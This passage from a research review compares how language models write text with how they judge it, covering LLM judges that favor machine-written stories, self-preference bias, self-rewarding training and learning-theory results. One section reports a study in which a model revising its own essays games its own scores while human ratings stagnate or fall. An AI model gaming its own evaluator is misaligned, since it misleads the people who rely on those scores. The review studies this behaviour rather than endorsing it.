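In these curves, the shift for the rating request falls by about half, from 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. The shift for the writing request falls from 0.011 to 0.008. This makes sense because each new token gives the model more of the poem to predict from and makes the request a smaller part of the context.

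If the curves continued unchanged, they would cross at about token 270, and the rating request would then cause the smaller shift. But the 0.0016 in the first curve could be anything from 0 to 0.0165, so the crossing is little more than a guess. The rate of decay also varied widely with the prompts' wording, and in the Gemma and Qwen models the two shifts did not converge.

#### What the shift leaves open

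The researchers deliberately collected no ratings from the models, because a model's answer would also depend on its ability to talk about language. People didn't rate the poems either, so the study has no ratings to compare with the probabilities. It measures the size of each shift but not its direction, and therefore doesn't show whether a rating request makes good poems more probable than bad ones.

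The shifts are also small compared with what stays the same. A token that was probable under one type of request, writing or rating, was almost always probable under the other. Within a poem, token probabilities under the two types had an average correlation of 0.97 to 0.98, compared with about 0.99 or higher between two writing requests.

The larger shift might also come from a change in the poem's likely author. After a request to write, the next lines should be the model's own reply. After "Here is a poem", they could be by a child, a published poet or the person asking, and each would choose different words. A model that only predicts text should adjust for this even if it has no separate way of judging. This explanation also fits the way the shift fades, since a poem's first lines already reveal much about its style. Asking the model to copy out or translate someone else's poem would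 help separate the two explanations. If that shifted the probabilities as much as asking it to rate the poem, the cause would more likely be the change of author than the task of judging.

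## Stories and essays: judges that prefer machine writing

Readers disagree about what makes a story good, so researchers have no correct answers against which to check a model's judgments of stories. They can only compare its judgments with those of particular people, and the result depends on whom they ask.

### Professional stories and expert readers

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) started with 12 short stories published in The New Yorker, including work by Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. The researchers reduced each story to a one-sentence plot and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 write their own versions. The models' first drafts were too short, so the researchers had them expand each one until it was within 200 words of the original.

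Ten experts, including writing teachers and literary agents, read the stories without knowing who had written them. Three experts read each story and answered 14 yes/no questions about it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for three of the questions and for all 14.

| Question | New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the setting believable to the senses? | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
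| Does the story have a subtext? | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Is the form original? | 63.9 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| All 14 questions | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 |

The experts also ranked the four stories that shared a plot and put the New Yorker story first 89% of the time. This comparison is demanding for the models because the magazine prints only a small selection of what professionals write. Repeated expansion may also have padded the models' stories.

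Chakrabarty and colleagues then put the same questions to three models, and no model's answers correlated positively with the experts'. The experts agreed moderately with one another on single questions (average kappa 0.41) and more strongly on how many tests a story passed (Pearson correlation 0.69). The experts therefore shared an opinion that the models could have matched, but these 2023 models failed to match it when judging stories, as they had when writing them.

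### Experts and ordinary readers

Newer work suggests that people judge fiction by at least two different standards. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from master's programs in creative writing, compete with three models. Each wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The same 28 writers and 131 ordinary readers then compared human and AI passages blind.

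The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the models had only a prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Ordinary readers preferred the AI passage in both conditions. They mostly explained their choices by how clear a passage was, while the experts cited narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

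A judge that always picked the AI passage would agree with the experts on 17.3% of the first set of comparisons and 62% of the second, and with ordinary readers on more than half of each set. A preference for machine writing therefore departs from expert taste in some conditions and roughly matches popular taste in others.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) finds a similar split within a single judge. The model's scores for novelty followed the preferences of both experts and crowd workers, but its scores for how well expressions suited their context followed only those of the crowd workers.

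*LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, reports more encouraging results for models as judges. The strongest off-the-shelf models judged almost as well as models fine-tuned for the task. But the benchmark infers people's preferences from Reddit upvotes, which also depend on when a story was posted and how many people saw it.

### Eleven ratings of human and machine stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) is the most direct test of a preference for machine writing. It used 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts and 100 stories by five recent models, 20 each from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

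A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing which ones people had written. Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model from 2024, rated them on the same scale. It scored each quality in a separate query, so its score for a story's fluency, for example, could not affect its score for originality.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
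|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
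| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the AI stories slightly higher on every quality except surprise. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and two such results out of 11 comparisons are weak evidence. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, by an average of 0.40 points, compared with 0.14 for people.

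The judge's preference for AI stories may be stronger than these averages suggest. On overall creativity, it scored AI stories 0.10 higher than human stories, about the same as the 0.11 gap in people's ratings. But it gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5, so its gap could not have been larger. On six of the qualities, it gave every AI story the maximum score, so its scores did not separate better AI stories from worse ones.

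The human stories received more varied scores, which made it possible to compare the judge's rankings with people's, and these mostly did not match. Kendall's tau was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores also seem to reflect different qualities from people's. People's creativity scores followed their scores for novelty, originality and surprise most closely, along with value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's followed elaboration most closely and had no correlation with surprise.

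Part of the disagreement may come from the human ratings. Each story had only about two, and an average of two ratings is noisy, which lowers any correlation. Of the 115 participants, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. If many participants read those translations, they were judging human stories that a model had reworded, which would hide some of the difference in style from the AI stories. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts.

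### Human and machine text in 20 datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison that covers more kinds of text. The paper compares ratings from 11 models with human ratings on JUDGE-BENCH, a benchmark of 20 datasets. GPT-4o's ratings had an average Spearman's rho of 0.50 with people's on graded scales and an average kappa of 0.28 on categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". Every model had low agreement with people on how engaging a reply was, the quality in the benchmark closest to taste.

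All the models agreed with people more on human-written items than on machine-generated ones. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward machine-generated text. They chart the difference without giving averages, but one can estimate it from the published scores for each dataset. In the table below, the "other" datasets contain mostly machine-generated text, and some datasets count twice because they have both graded and categorical ratings.

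| Datasets | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, human-written (2), rho | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Graded, other (13), rho | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Categories, human-written (3), kappa | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Categories, other (14), kappa | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Categories, other, without medical and chatbot safety (10), kappa | 0.42 | 0.41 |

In category ratings, excluding four sets about safety nearly eliminates the advantage of human-written text for GPT-4o and reverses it for Llama. The models did badly on those four sets for other reasons. On medical questions, GPT-4o gave a usable verdict only 35% of the time, and the researchers replaced the unusable ones with random verdicts. On chatbot replies, models avoided labeling anything safe.

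In both human-written datasets with graded scales, raters judged whether a reply plausibly belongs to a conversation. People agree unusually well on this question, so models may score higher on these datasets because the task is easier. All the models also correlated better with non-experts than with experts, which fits the split over fiction. But the conversation ratings came from non-experts, so the easier task may help explain that result too.

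Lower agreement is also different from favoritism, because a judge that overrates every machine-written text by the same amount does not change the correlation across those texts. JUDGE-BENCH shows that agreement varies greatly between tasks, from a kappa of 0.84 for GPT-4o on ordinary instruction-following to −0.24 on one of the safety datasets. The story experiment is better evidence that judges overrate machine text, because the same people and the same judge rated both human and machine stories.

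### Favoring one's own text

Tutone and colleagues describe the judge's leaning as self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories. Strictly, self-preference means that a judge favors its own text over equally good text by others. Counting how often a judge picks its own text can't establish this, because its text may be better.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, deal with this by taking human choices as the standard. Their measure amounts to

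self-preference = P(judge picks its own text | people prefer that text) − P(judge picks the other text | people prefer the other text)

Suppose people prefer the text the judge wrote in 100 pairs and the other text in another 100. The judge agrees with them on 90 of the first 100 and 60 of the second, so its self-preference is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. An inaccurate judge without this bias would be wrong equally often in both groups and score zero.

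#### Recognition or familiarity

A model may prefer machine writing because it recognises the writing as its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those by people and other models more often than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned models to make them better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own summaries, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference. But fine-tuning can change more than one ability at a time, so something else could have caused both changes.

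The other explanation is that a judge may give higher scores to text it assigns a high probability, whoever wrote it. A model's own text tends to be probable under that model. Wataoka and colleagues found that models rated low-perplexity (high-probability) texts higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written them.

The story experiment fits the familiarity explanation better, since Llama favored stories by five other models. Tutone and colleagues also measured each story's perplexity, or how hard its wording was for the judge to predict. Stories with higher perplexity tended to score lower on all 11 qualities, most clearly on originality and novelty.

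This correlation covers human and AI stories together, so it could arise because AI stories are more predictable and the judge likes them for some other reason. Among the human stories alone, higher perplexity under a smaller Llama model still went with lower scores from the judge. But clumsy writing is also improbable, and people gave somewhat lower scores to high-perplexity stories too. To separate familiarity from quality, researchers could reword stories to make them more or less predictable without changing readers' ratings. The two explanations may also partly overlap, because a model could recognise its own text by how probable it is.

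#### Bias inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal causes of a different set of biases. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that left the content unchanged, such as a claim about who wrote the answer or what other reviewers thought of it. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

Negative cues lowered scores much more than positive ones raised them. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered its score by 1.56 points on average. The label "GPT-2:" lowered scores by 0.38, while "GPT-4:" raised them by only about 0.01. A few extra explanatory phrases raised them by about 0.16. If the effect of the GPT-4 label is also small for fiction, a judge's high scores for AI stories probably don't come from inferring that a capable model wrote them.

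The researchers then compared the judge's hidden states with and without a cue. The states differed mainly along a few directions, which are fixed patterns of change to the numbers in a hidden state. Adding such a pattern while the judge read an unaltered answer produced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer brought the score close to the original. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

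The method used by Xu and colleagues could help test whether judges prefer machine stories because the wording is familiar. If researchers found a pattern that separates familiar from unfamiliar wording, they could subtract it and see whether the judge still preferred machine stories. They would also have to check that the judge could still tell good stories from bad ones. Xu and colleagues did not test whether judges favor their own text, and their questions come from benchmarks of facts, reasoning and social judgement instead of fiction.

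### Revising and training against a model's own scores

A judge's biases matter more when a writer revises to raise its scores. In the experiment on summaries, one round of GPT-4o's feedback moved its revisions toward human priorities. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated rounds. One model both edited an essay and scored it, and each new version responded to the feedback on the last. The model's scores went up while human ratings stagnated or fell.

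Suppose a judge overrates ornate phrasing, and only the third of three revisions contains any. People would give the revisions 6, 7 and 5 points, but the judge gives them 6, 7 and 8, so the writer keeps the third. The next round starts from that version, and the judge rewards still more ornament. The problem is worse when the same model writes and judges, because it readily produces what it overrates. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between the judge's scores and people's also depended on the model's size and on how much of the conversation the writer and the judge shared.

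Training on a model's own verdicts has nevertheless produced gains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on human-written examples of following instructions and of scoring answers. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each of many new instructions.
2. The same model scores every response out of five.
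3. The best and worst responses to an instruction form a pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation makes the model more likely to write responses like the better one.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% after the first round of training to 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. It also became a better judge, agreeing more often with human rankings of responses. However, its average response grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, and a GPT-4 model picked the winners. LLM judges often favor longer responses, so some of the gain may come from a preference that the model and the GPT-4 judge share.

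*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses both weaknesses. The model also assesses its own verdicts and trains on the better ones, and the method limits length when it selects responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Longer answers therefore can't explain the whole gain, though a GPT-4 model again did the grading.

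These gains are for general instructions, many of them requests for information or practical help. The method needs a judge that can tell a model's better responses from its worse ones, but Llama 3.3 gave all 100 AI stories five out of five for creativity, so those scores would have produced no training pairs. A finer scale or direct comparisons might produce pairs, but if the judge then favored the more predictable story in each pair, training would make the model's fiction even more predictable.

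## Why one training objective leaves the two roles loosely connected

A language model uses the same weights, trained by next-token prediction, to judge text and to write it. But GPT-4o follows human priorities better when it judges summaries than when it writes them, while GPT-5 fills a gap in a story with the right word more reliably than it judges the finished sentence. An explanation in which the same role is always better can therefore cover only some of the cases.

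### A request for a good text and a question about a text

Suppose a model can write only two summaries of a post, a short one (A) and a long one (B). Without further instructions, it writes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. As a judge, it calls A good with probability 0.8 and B good with probability 0.4, so it prefers A.

Now someone asks the model for a good summary. Assume that the model is coherent, meaning that all its answers come from one joint distribution over texts and verdicts. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of getting A:

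P(A | good) = P(good | A) × P(A) / [P(good | A) × P(A) + P(good | B) × P(B)] = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36) = 0.18

The model writes the summary it rates lower 82% of the time, without any error in its reasoning. Odds make the cause easier to see:

P(A | good) / P(B | good) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(good | A) / P(good | B)] = 1/9 × 2 = 2/9

The model writes B nine times as often as A. Its verdicts double the odds of A, but B is still more common. A would become more common than B only if the model were more than nine times as likely to call A good as to call B good.

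This coherent model would also do badly on a test of generator-validator consistency, because it would call the summaries it had written on request good only 47% of the time (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.4). Its judgments could still be useful for choosing among drafts. Ten ordinary drafts have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one copy of A, which the judge can then pick out.

The experiment with "the" and "a" fits this explanation well. Many models wrote "a" where the story required "the", but judged the same "a" to be wrong when they read it. A strong tendency to repeat the story's "a" would produce that result even in a coherent model. The correction Rodriguez and colleagues used for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" relies on the same equation, because it removes the effect of how common a phrase is.

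The main summary result fits less well than one might expect. Oh and colleagues compared summaries that a model had written for different target scores. For a coherent model, the habit of writing long texts cancels out of that comparison:

P(y | score 5) / P(y | score 1) = [P(score 5 | y) / P(score 1 | y)] × [P(score 1) / P(score 5)]

P(y), the model's ordinary probability of writing y, has dropped out. In the example, the model writes A 18% of the time when asked for a good summary but less than 4% of the time when asked for a bad one (0.02 / 0.56). Its good summaries are therefore shorter on average than its bad ones, which matches its verdicts. A general habit of writing at length can explain why GPT-4o wrote 93 words on the gas bill, but not why its summaries grew longer as the target score rose. To produce that pattern, GPT-4o would have to be incoherent, or favor length much more when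 judging its own summaries than when judging the ones in the human data.

### Why a real model need not be coherent

A model that copied the distribution of its training text perfectly would judge and write consistently, because the same distribution determines the conditional probabilities used in both roles. Real models only approximate that distribution. Training adjusts the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and no term in the loss compares the probability of "good" after a text with the probability of that text after a request for a good one. The two are consistent only if the model learns both from examples or generalizes from one to the other.

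In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that models can fail badly at this kind of generalization. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions of fictional celebrities, then paired them at random so that no model could already know the facts. Some celebrities always appeared name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others always appeared description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". A model fine-tuned on one order and prompted in the other was no more likely to produce the correct completion than random words.

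More training text does not remove the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, by which a few items are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens. The researchers therefore trained models on each text twice, once forward and once in reverse, keeping units such as names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tests than models trained the usual way.

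The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learned by next-token prediction, with GLM, which learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. In a reversal test, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

A review usually follows the work it discusses, and often the work isn't on the page. A model trained on many poems followed by praise could learn which poems earn praise without learning to write one when asked for a good poem. But this is an extrapolation from the reversal curse. The link between an invented name and an invented description is arbitrary, whereas good poems have features in common that a model could learn to use in both roles. The reversal curse shows that next-token prediction can leave a model incoherent, but it is unknown how much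 incoherence there is between writing and judging.

Incoherence could make either role the better one, so it fits results in both directions. It is also a possible mechanism for West and colleagues' suggestion that training on text rewards understanding only indirectly. But because it fits every outcome, it predicts little unless it can be used to predict which role does better from how often each order appears in the training text.

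### Many choices or one

Suppose a model writes a text of 100 tokens and gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. If one wrong token spoils the text, the model succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. A one-token verdict with the same accuracy is right 99% of the time. To write correct texts that often, the model would need to get 99.99% of its tokens right.

Real writing leaves more room for error, because many positions have several acceptable tokens and a model can sometimes correct a mistake later, as models did when researchers inserted errors into their reasoning. If the model corrects nine mistakes in ten, only one token in a thousand is an uncorrected mistake, and the success rate rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

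A short verdict can also depend on many steps. To approve a 100-step proof, a judge must find no fault with any step. If it wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, it approves only 37% of correct proofs. Rejecting a flawed proof is easier, because one detected error is enough. Having fewer choices to make therefore helps a judge mainly when a single visible flaw decides the verdict.

This explanation matches GPT-4's results with strict constraints, where the model was often better at checking a text than at producing one. But it can't explain results from tasks that require one word in either role. For example, GPT-4.1 was better at supplying a missing color than at answering true or false.

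Small choices can also add up to a result that can't be seen in any one of them, such as a text's length. If a model stops after each sentence with probability 1/3, its summaries average three sentences. If the probability is 1/4, they average four. Either probability seems reasonable at the end of any one sentence, but a judge sees the whole summary and can object to its length.

### When a poor classifier must be a poor writer

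*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of the claim that writing is harder than judging. It divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. It then defines a classification test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E.

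Nobody asks the model for a verdict in this test. An item counts as "valid" if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The theorem, in its simplest form, is

writing error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ

The writing error is the probability that the model writes something in E. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability of all texts above the threshold under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

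A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong about the valid date and right about every error, which gives a classification error of 0.5 when the two classes are weighted equally. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error is 364/365, also 99.7%.

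The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. Each valid text that the classifier rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives texts at or below this threshold the same total probability as the training text does. Valid texts can hold at most |V|/|E| of that total, so errors must hold the rest. Each kind of mistake concerns half of the test, so the share of errors accepted and the share of valid texts rejected add up to twice the classification error.

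The theorem can also be stated using the correction for chance applied to trivia judges. Guessing gets half of this test right, so the classifier's chance-corrected accuracy is 1 − 2 × its error. If |V|/|E| and δ are small, a model's writing accuracy therefore cannot be much higher than its chance-corrected classification accuracy.

#### The assumptions behind the bound

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, and they expect the errors in real text to make models err more. Their argument also requires δ to be small. They argue that if δ were not zero, one could lower the training loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together, so a model trained close to a minimum of the loss should have a small δ. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches its training text poorly and has a large δ.

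The theory also predicts a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model without post-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave a similar bound, and the newer paper extends it to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know".

The theorem's classifier uses likelihood, whereas an LLM judge answers a question. In the grammar experiments, the two methods often gave different answers, so a prompted judge can be worse than the theorem's classifier. A model can also judge worse than it writes, as GPT-3.5 did on trivia. In addition, the test uses random errors, while the errors that mislead judges tend to be close to the truth.

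### Writing well without being able to judge

Other theorems point the opposite way. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings or numbers, from a known list that may itself be infinite. The opponent reveals the language's members one at a time, eventually naming every one. After each, the algorithm must produce a new member and gets no feedback. It wins if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid.

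Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can win for every countable list, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. By contrast, Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown earlier that no algorithm can always work out which language the opponent picked.

Sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers show the difference. Suppose the list contains every such sequence, some with a first number and some running forever in both directions. After seeing 4 and 10, an algorithm can safely write 16, 22 and 28, because every sequence on the list that contains 4 and 10 also contains those. But it may never learn which sequence the numbers come from. The opponent can reveal −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "all whole numbers from −1 up". The opponent then reveals −2 and continues upward until the algorithm guesses "from −2 up", and repeats this with ever lower numbers.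 If the algorithm ever stops changing its guess, the opponent can make that guess wrong. If it never stops, the opponent eventually reveals every whole number, so the true answer is "all whole numbers", and the algorithm never settles on it.

#### Safe but narrow writing

As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, the general algorithm keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from a language far along the chain. The true language eventually joins the chain, and every later language is a subset of it, so the output is valid.

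The algorithm may, however, write from an ever smaller part of the language. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this trade-off between validity and breadth is necessary. Kalai and colleagues cite later proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either make errors or fail to cover all valid outputs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that some collections of languages allow generation only if errors are tolerated indefinitely, though the share of errors can fall to zero.

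The two sets of theorems are compatible because they set different standards for writing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can keep to a subset of the language where its output is safely valid, while the model of Kalai and colleagues has to reproduce the full distribution of its training text. A model that covers only half of that distribution can have a δ of about 0.5, which greatly weakens the lower bound on its errors.

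#### From identifying a language to judging a text

A judge doesn't have to identify the whole language. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a task closer to judging. Their detector sees valid statements one at a time, can check whether a model produces a given statement, and must decide whether the model ever produces an invalid one. They prove that this task is exactly as hard as identifying the language, and therefore impossible for most collections of languages.

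The result changes if the detector also receives invalid statements labeled as invalid, because it can then succeed for every countable collection. It only has to classify the model as reliable until it receives a labeled error that the model produces.

If training on ordinary text amounts to seeing only valid examples, this theory suggests that a model could learn to write before it learns to judge, and that human feedback should help it judge. But ordinary text includes corrections, bad reviews and marked exams, which are labeled errors of a sort. The detector also has to assess everything a model might write, whereas an LLM judge assesses one text at a time.

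In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) prove that the ability to write and the ability to classify single items can each exist without the other, which small examples with whole numbers illustrate. For writing, they ask whether some fixed number of distinct valid examples is always enough to make every later output valid. For classifying, they use standard definitions of learning from labeled examples.

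- Let every language contain zero, all the negative numbers and an arbitrary set of positive numbers. A writer can produce −1, −2, −3 and so on and always be right. A judge that knows whether each number from 1 to 100 belongs has learned nothing about 101.
- Divide the positive numbers into blocks: 1, then 2 and 3, then 4, 5 and 6, and so on. Let every language contain one block plus either all the even negative numbers or all the odd ones. A judge that learns the right answer after each guess needs at most two mistakes, one to find the block and one to find out whether the negatives are even or odd. A writer that has seen only a full block of 100 numbers must produce a negative number next and can only guess which kind. Larger blocks exist, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

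The judge in these examples learns from labels and the writer does not, so part of the difference between them comes from their training data. This is also true of real training, where the mix of plain text and human feedback varies by developer.

Of the experiments, the one on news summaries fits this theory best. GPT-4 could write an acceptable summary by keeping to safe statements, yet fail to reject a fluent summary with a changed name. The theorems only cover whether a text is valid, so they don't apply to whether a valid summary is too long.

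### Post-training on written output

Reinforcement learning from human preferences scores what a model writes. A flaw in those scores can therefore change the model's writing directly, but it changes the model's judgments only through the weights that writing and judging share.

Even a small flaw can have a large effect. When training rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the starting model, the best possible writer under that trade-off has the distribution

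new P(y) ∝ old P(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for each extra word. GPT-4o's long summary of the gas bill post has 32 more words than the short one, so it scores 0.32 higher if the two are otherwise equal. As a judge, the reward model gives the longer summary a chance of σ(0.32), or 58%, of being preferred. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of writing the longer summary by exp(0.32/0.1), or about 25. If both summaries were equally likely before training, the trained model writes the longer one 96% of the time.

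This would explain how the Tulu models could favor length over other features when writing, even though their reward models ranked the features in an order closer to people's. But the example assumes that training reaches the optimum, and no one has published a per-word bonus for these reward models.

#### Evidence from both roles

It is harder to establish whether post-training leaves verdicts mostly unchanged. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The probability GPT-4 gave to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right before the training, but matched it less well afterward. Choosing an answer from a list is closer to judging than to writing, so post-training affected more than GPT-4's prose.

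Experiments that trained models in one role and tested them in both give mixed results. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on its own verdicts, its responses grew much longer while its verdicts came closer to human rankings. This fits the idea that training can distort writing without harming judging. But in Bandyopadhyay's experiment, training on answers made models accept too many answers when they acted as judges.

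A stronger test would follow one model through each stage of post-training and compare both its judging and its writing with ratings from the same people. Models often answer questions poorly before post-training, so at that stage researchers would need to infer the model's judgments from its output probabilities or put worked examples in the prompt.

#### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues describe another way training can separate the roles. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by giving it, so developers who train for such scores encourage guessing.

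If someone then asks the same model whether its answer is correct, the best verdict is "no", because the answer is probably wrong. The model would contradict itself while following the best strategy in both roles. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a guess made with 30% confidence loses 6 points on average, so the writer should answer "I don't know".

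If models guess because exam scoring rewards it, they should often reject their own answers when they act as judges. In most of the experiments, judges instead approved wrong answers too readily, especially their own. Exam scoring may explain why models guess, but it can't explain why they then approve those guesses.

### What the model uses when it judges

The model may also take different information from its context in each role. For example, the judges in Bandyopadhyay's study gave little attention to the source passage, which could explain verdicts that miss a changed name.

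Alternatively, the model may encode a text's quality but fail to use it in the verdict. Li and colleagues looked for this information in each layer of small models, using the hidden states to predict DeepSeek's scores. They summarized each layer's hidden states for the whole prompt in several ways, such as averaging over tokens or taking the last token's state, and fitted a simple classifier to each summary. They then ranked the layers by how well they predicted the scores. The final classifier started with the best layer and added others from the top five only if doing so improved the result.

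The researchers kept the first classifiers simple so that a good prediction would reflect information already in the model rather than the classifier's computation. *Inside-Out* found a similar loss of information when models write answers, so a model can leave information unused in either role.

Neither study shows whether writing and judging use the same internal features. Li and colleagues recorded hidden states only while the models read judging prompts. One could apply their classifier to a model's hidden states as it writes and check whether it predicts the quality of the finished text. A stricter test would change those states during writing, much as Xu and colleagues did with judges' biases. If pushing the states toward "high quality" both improved the text and raised the verdict, the two roles would share at least some features.

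Weak reading can't explain why the judge did better than the writer on summaries, since GPT-4o needed no more information from the post to write a shorter one. Losing information on the way to the output could affect either role, but that alone doesn't explain why the writer so consistently errs toward longer summaries.

### How much of the gap is measurement

The summary study compares how a model writes with how people judge. Oh and colleagues assume that human preferences are the same in both settings, because the people in their data only judge finished texts. The study therefore doesn't measure how people write.

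People may also write differently from how they judge. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, for example, labelers often preferred a model's summaries to the ones people had written for their own posts. To compare GPT-4o with people more fairly, researchers could ask people to write five summaries of a post, aiming for scores 1 to 5, and calculate their factor scores in the same way. If people's summaries for higher scores were also nearly always longer, GPT-4o's very high length score would be due more to the task than to GPT-4o.

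Noise can also make the roles look less connected than they are. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard for a model. In either role, it is right 70% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones. Difficulty is then identical in both roles. But if the model answers each question once and judges one answer to it, the correlation between success in the two roles is only

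0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16

The 0.04 is the variance in difficulty (0.2²), and the 0.25 is the variance of a single result that is right half the time. With 20 attempts per question in each role, the correlation between the averages would be about 0.79. Lin and colleagues found partial correlations below 0.3 between answering a question and judging an answer to it. The link could therefore be stronger than these correlations indicate. For a model that gives the same response every time, the test would need reworded questions instead of repeated attempts.

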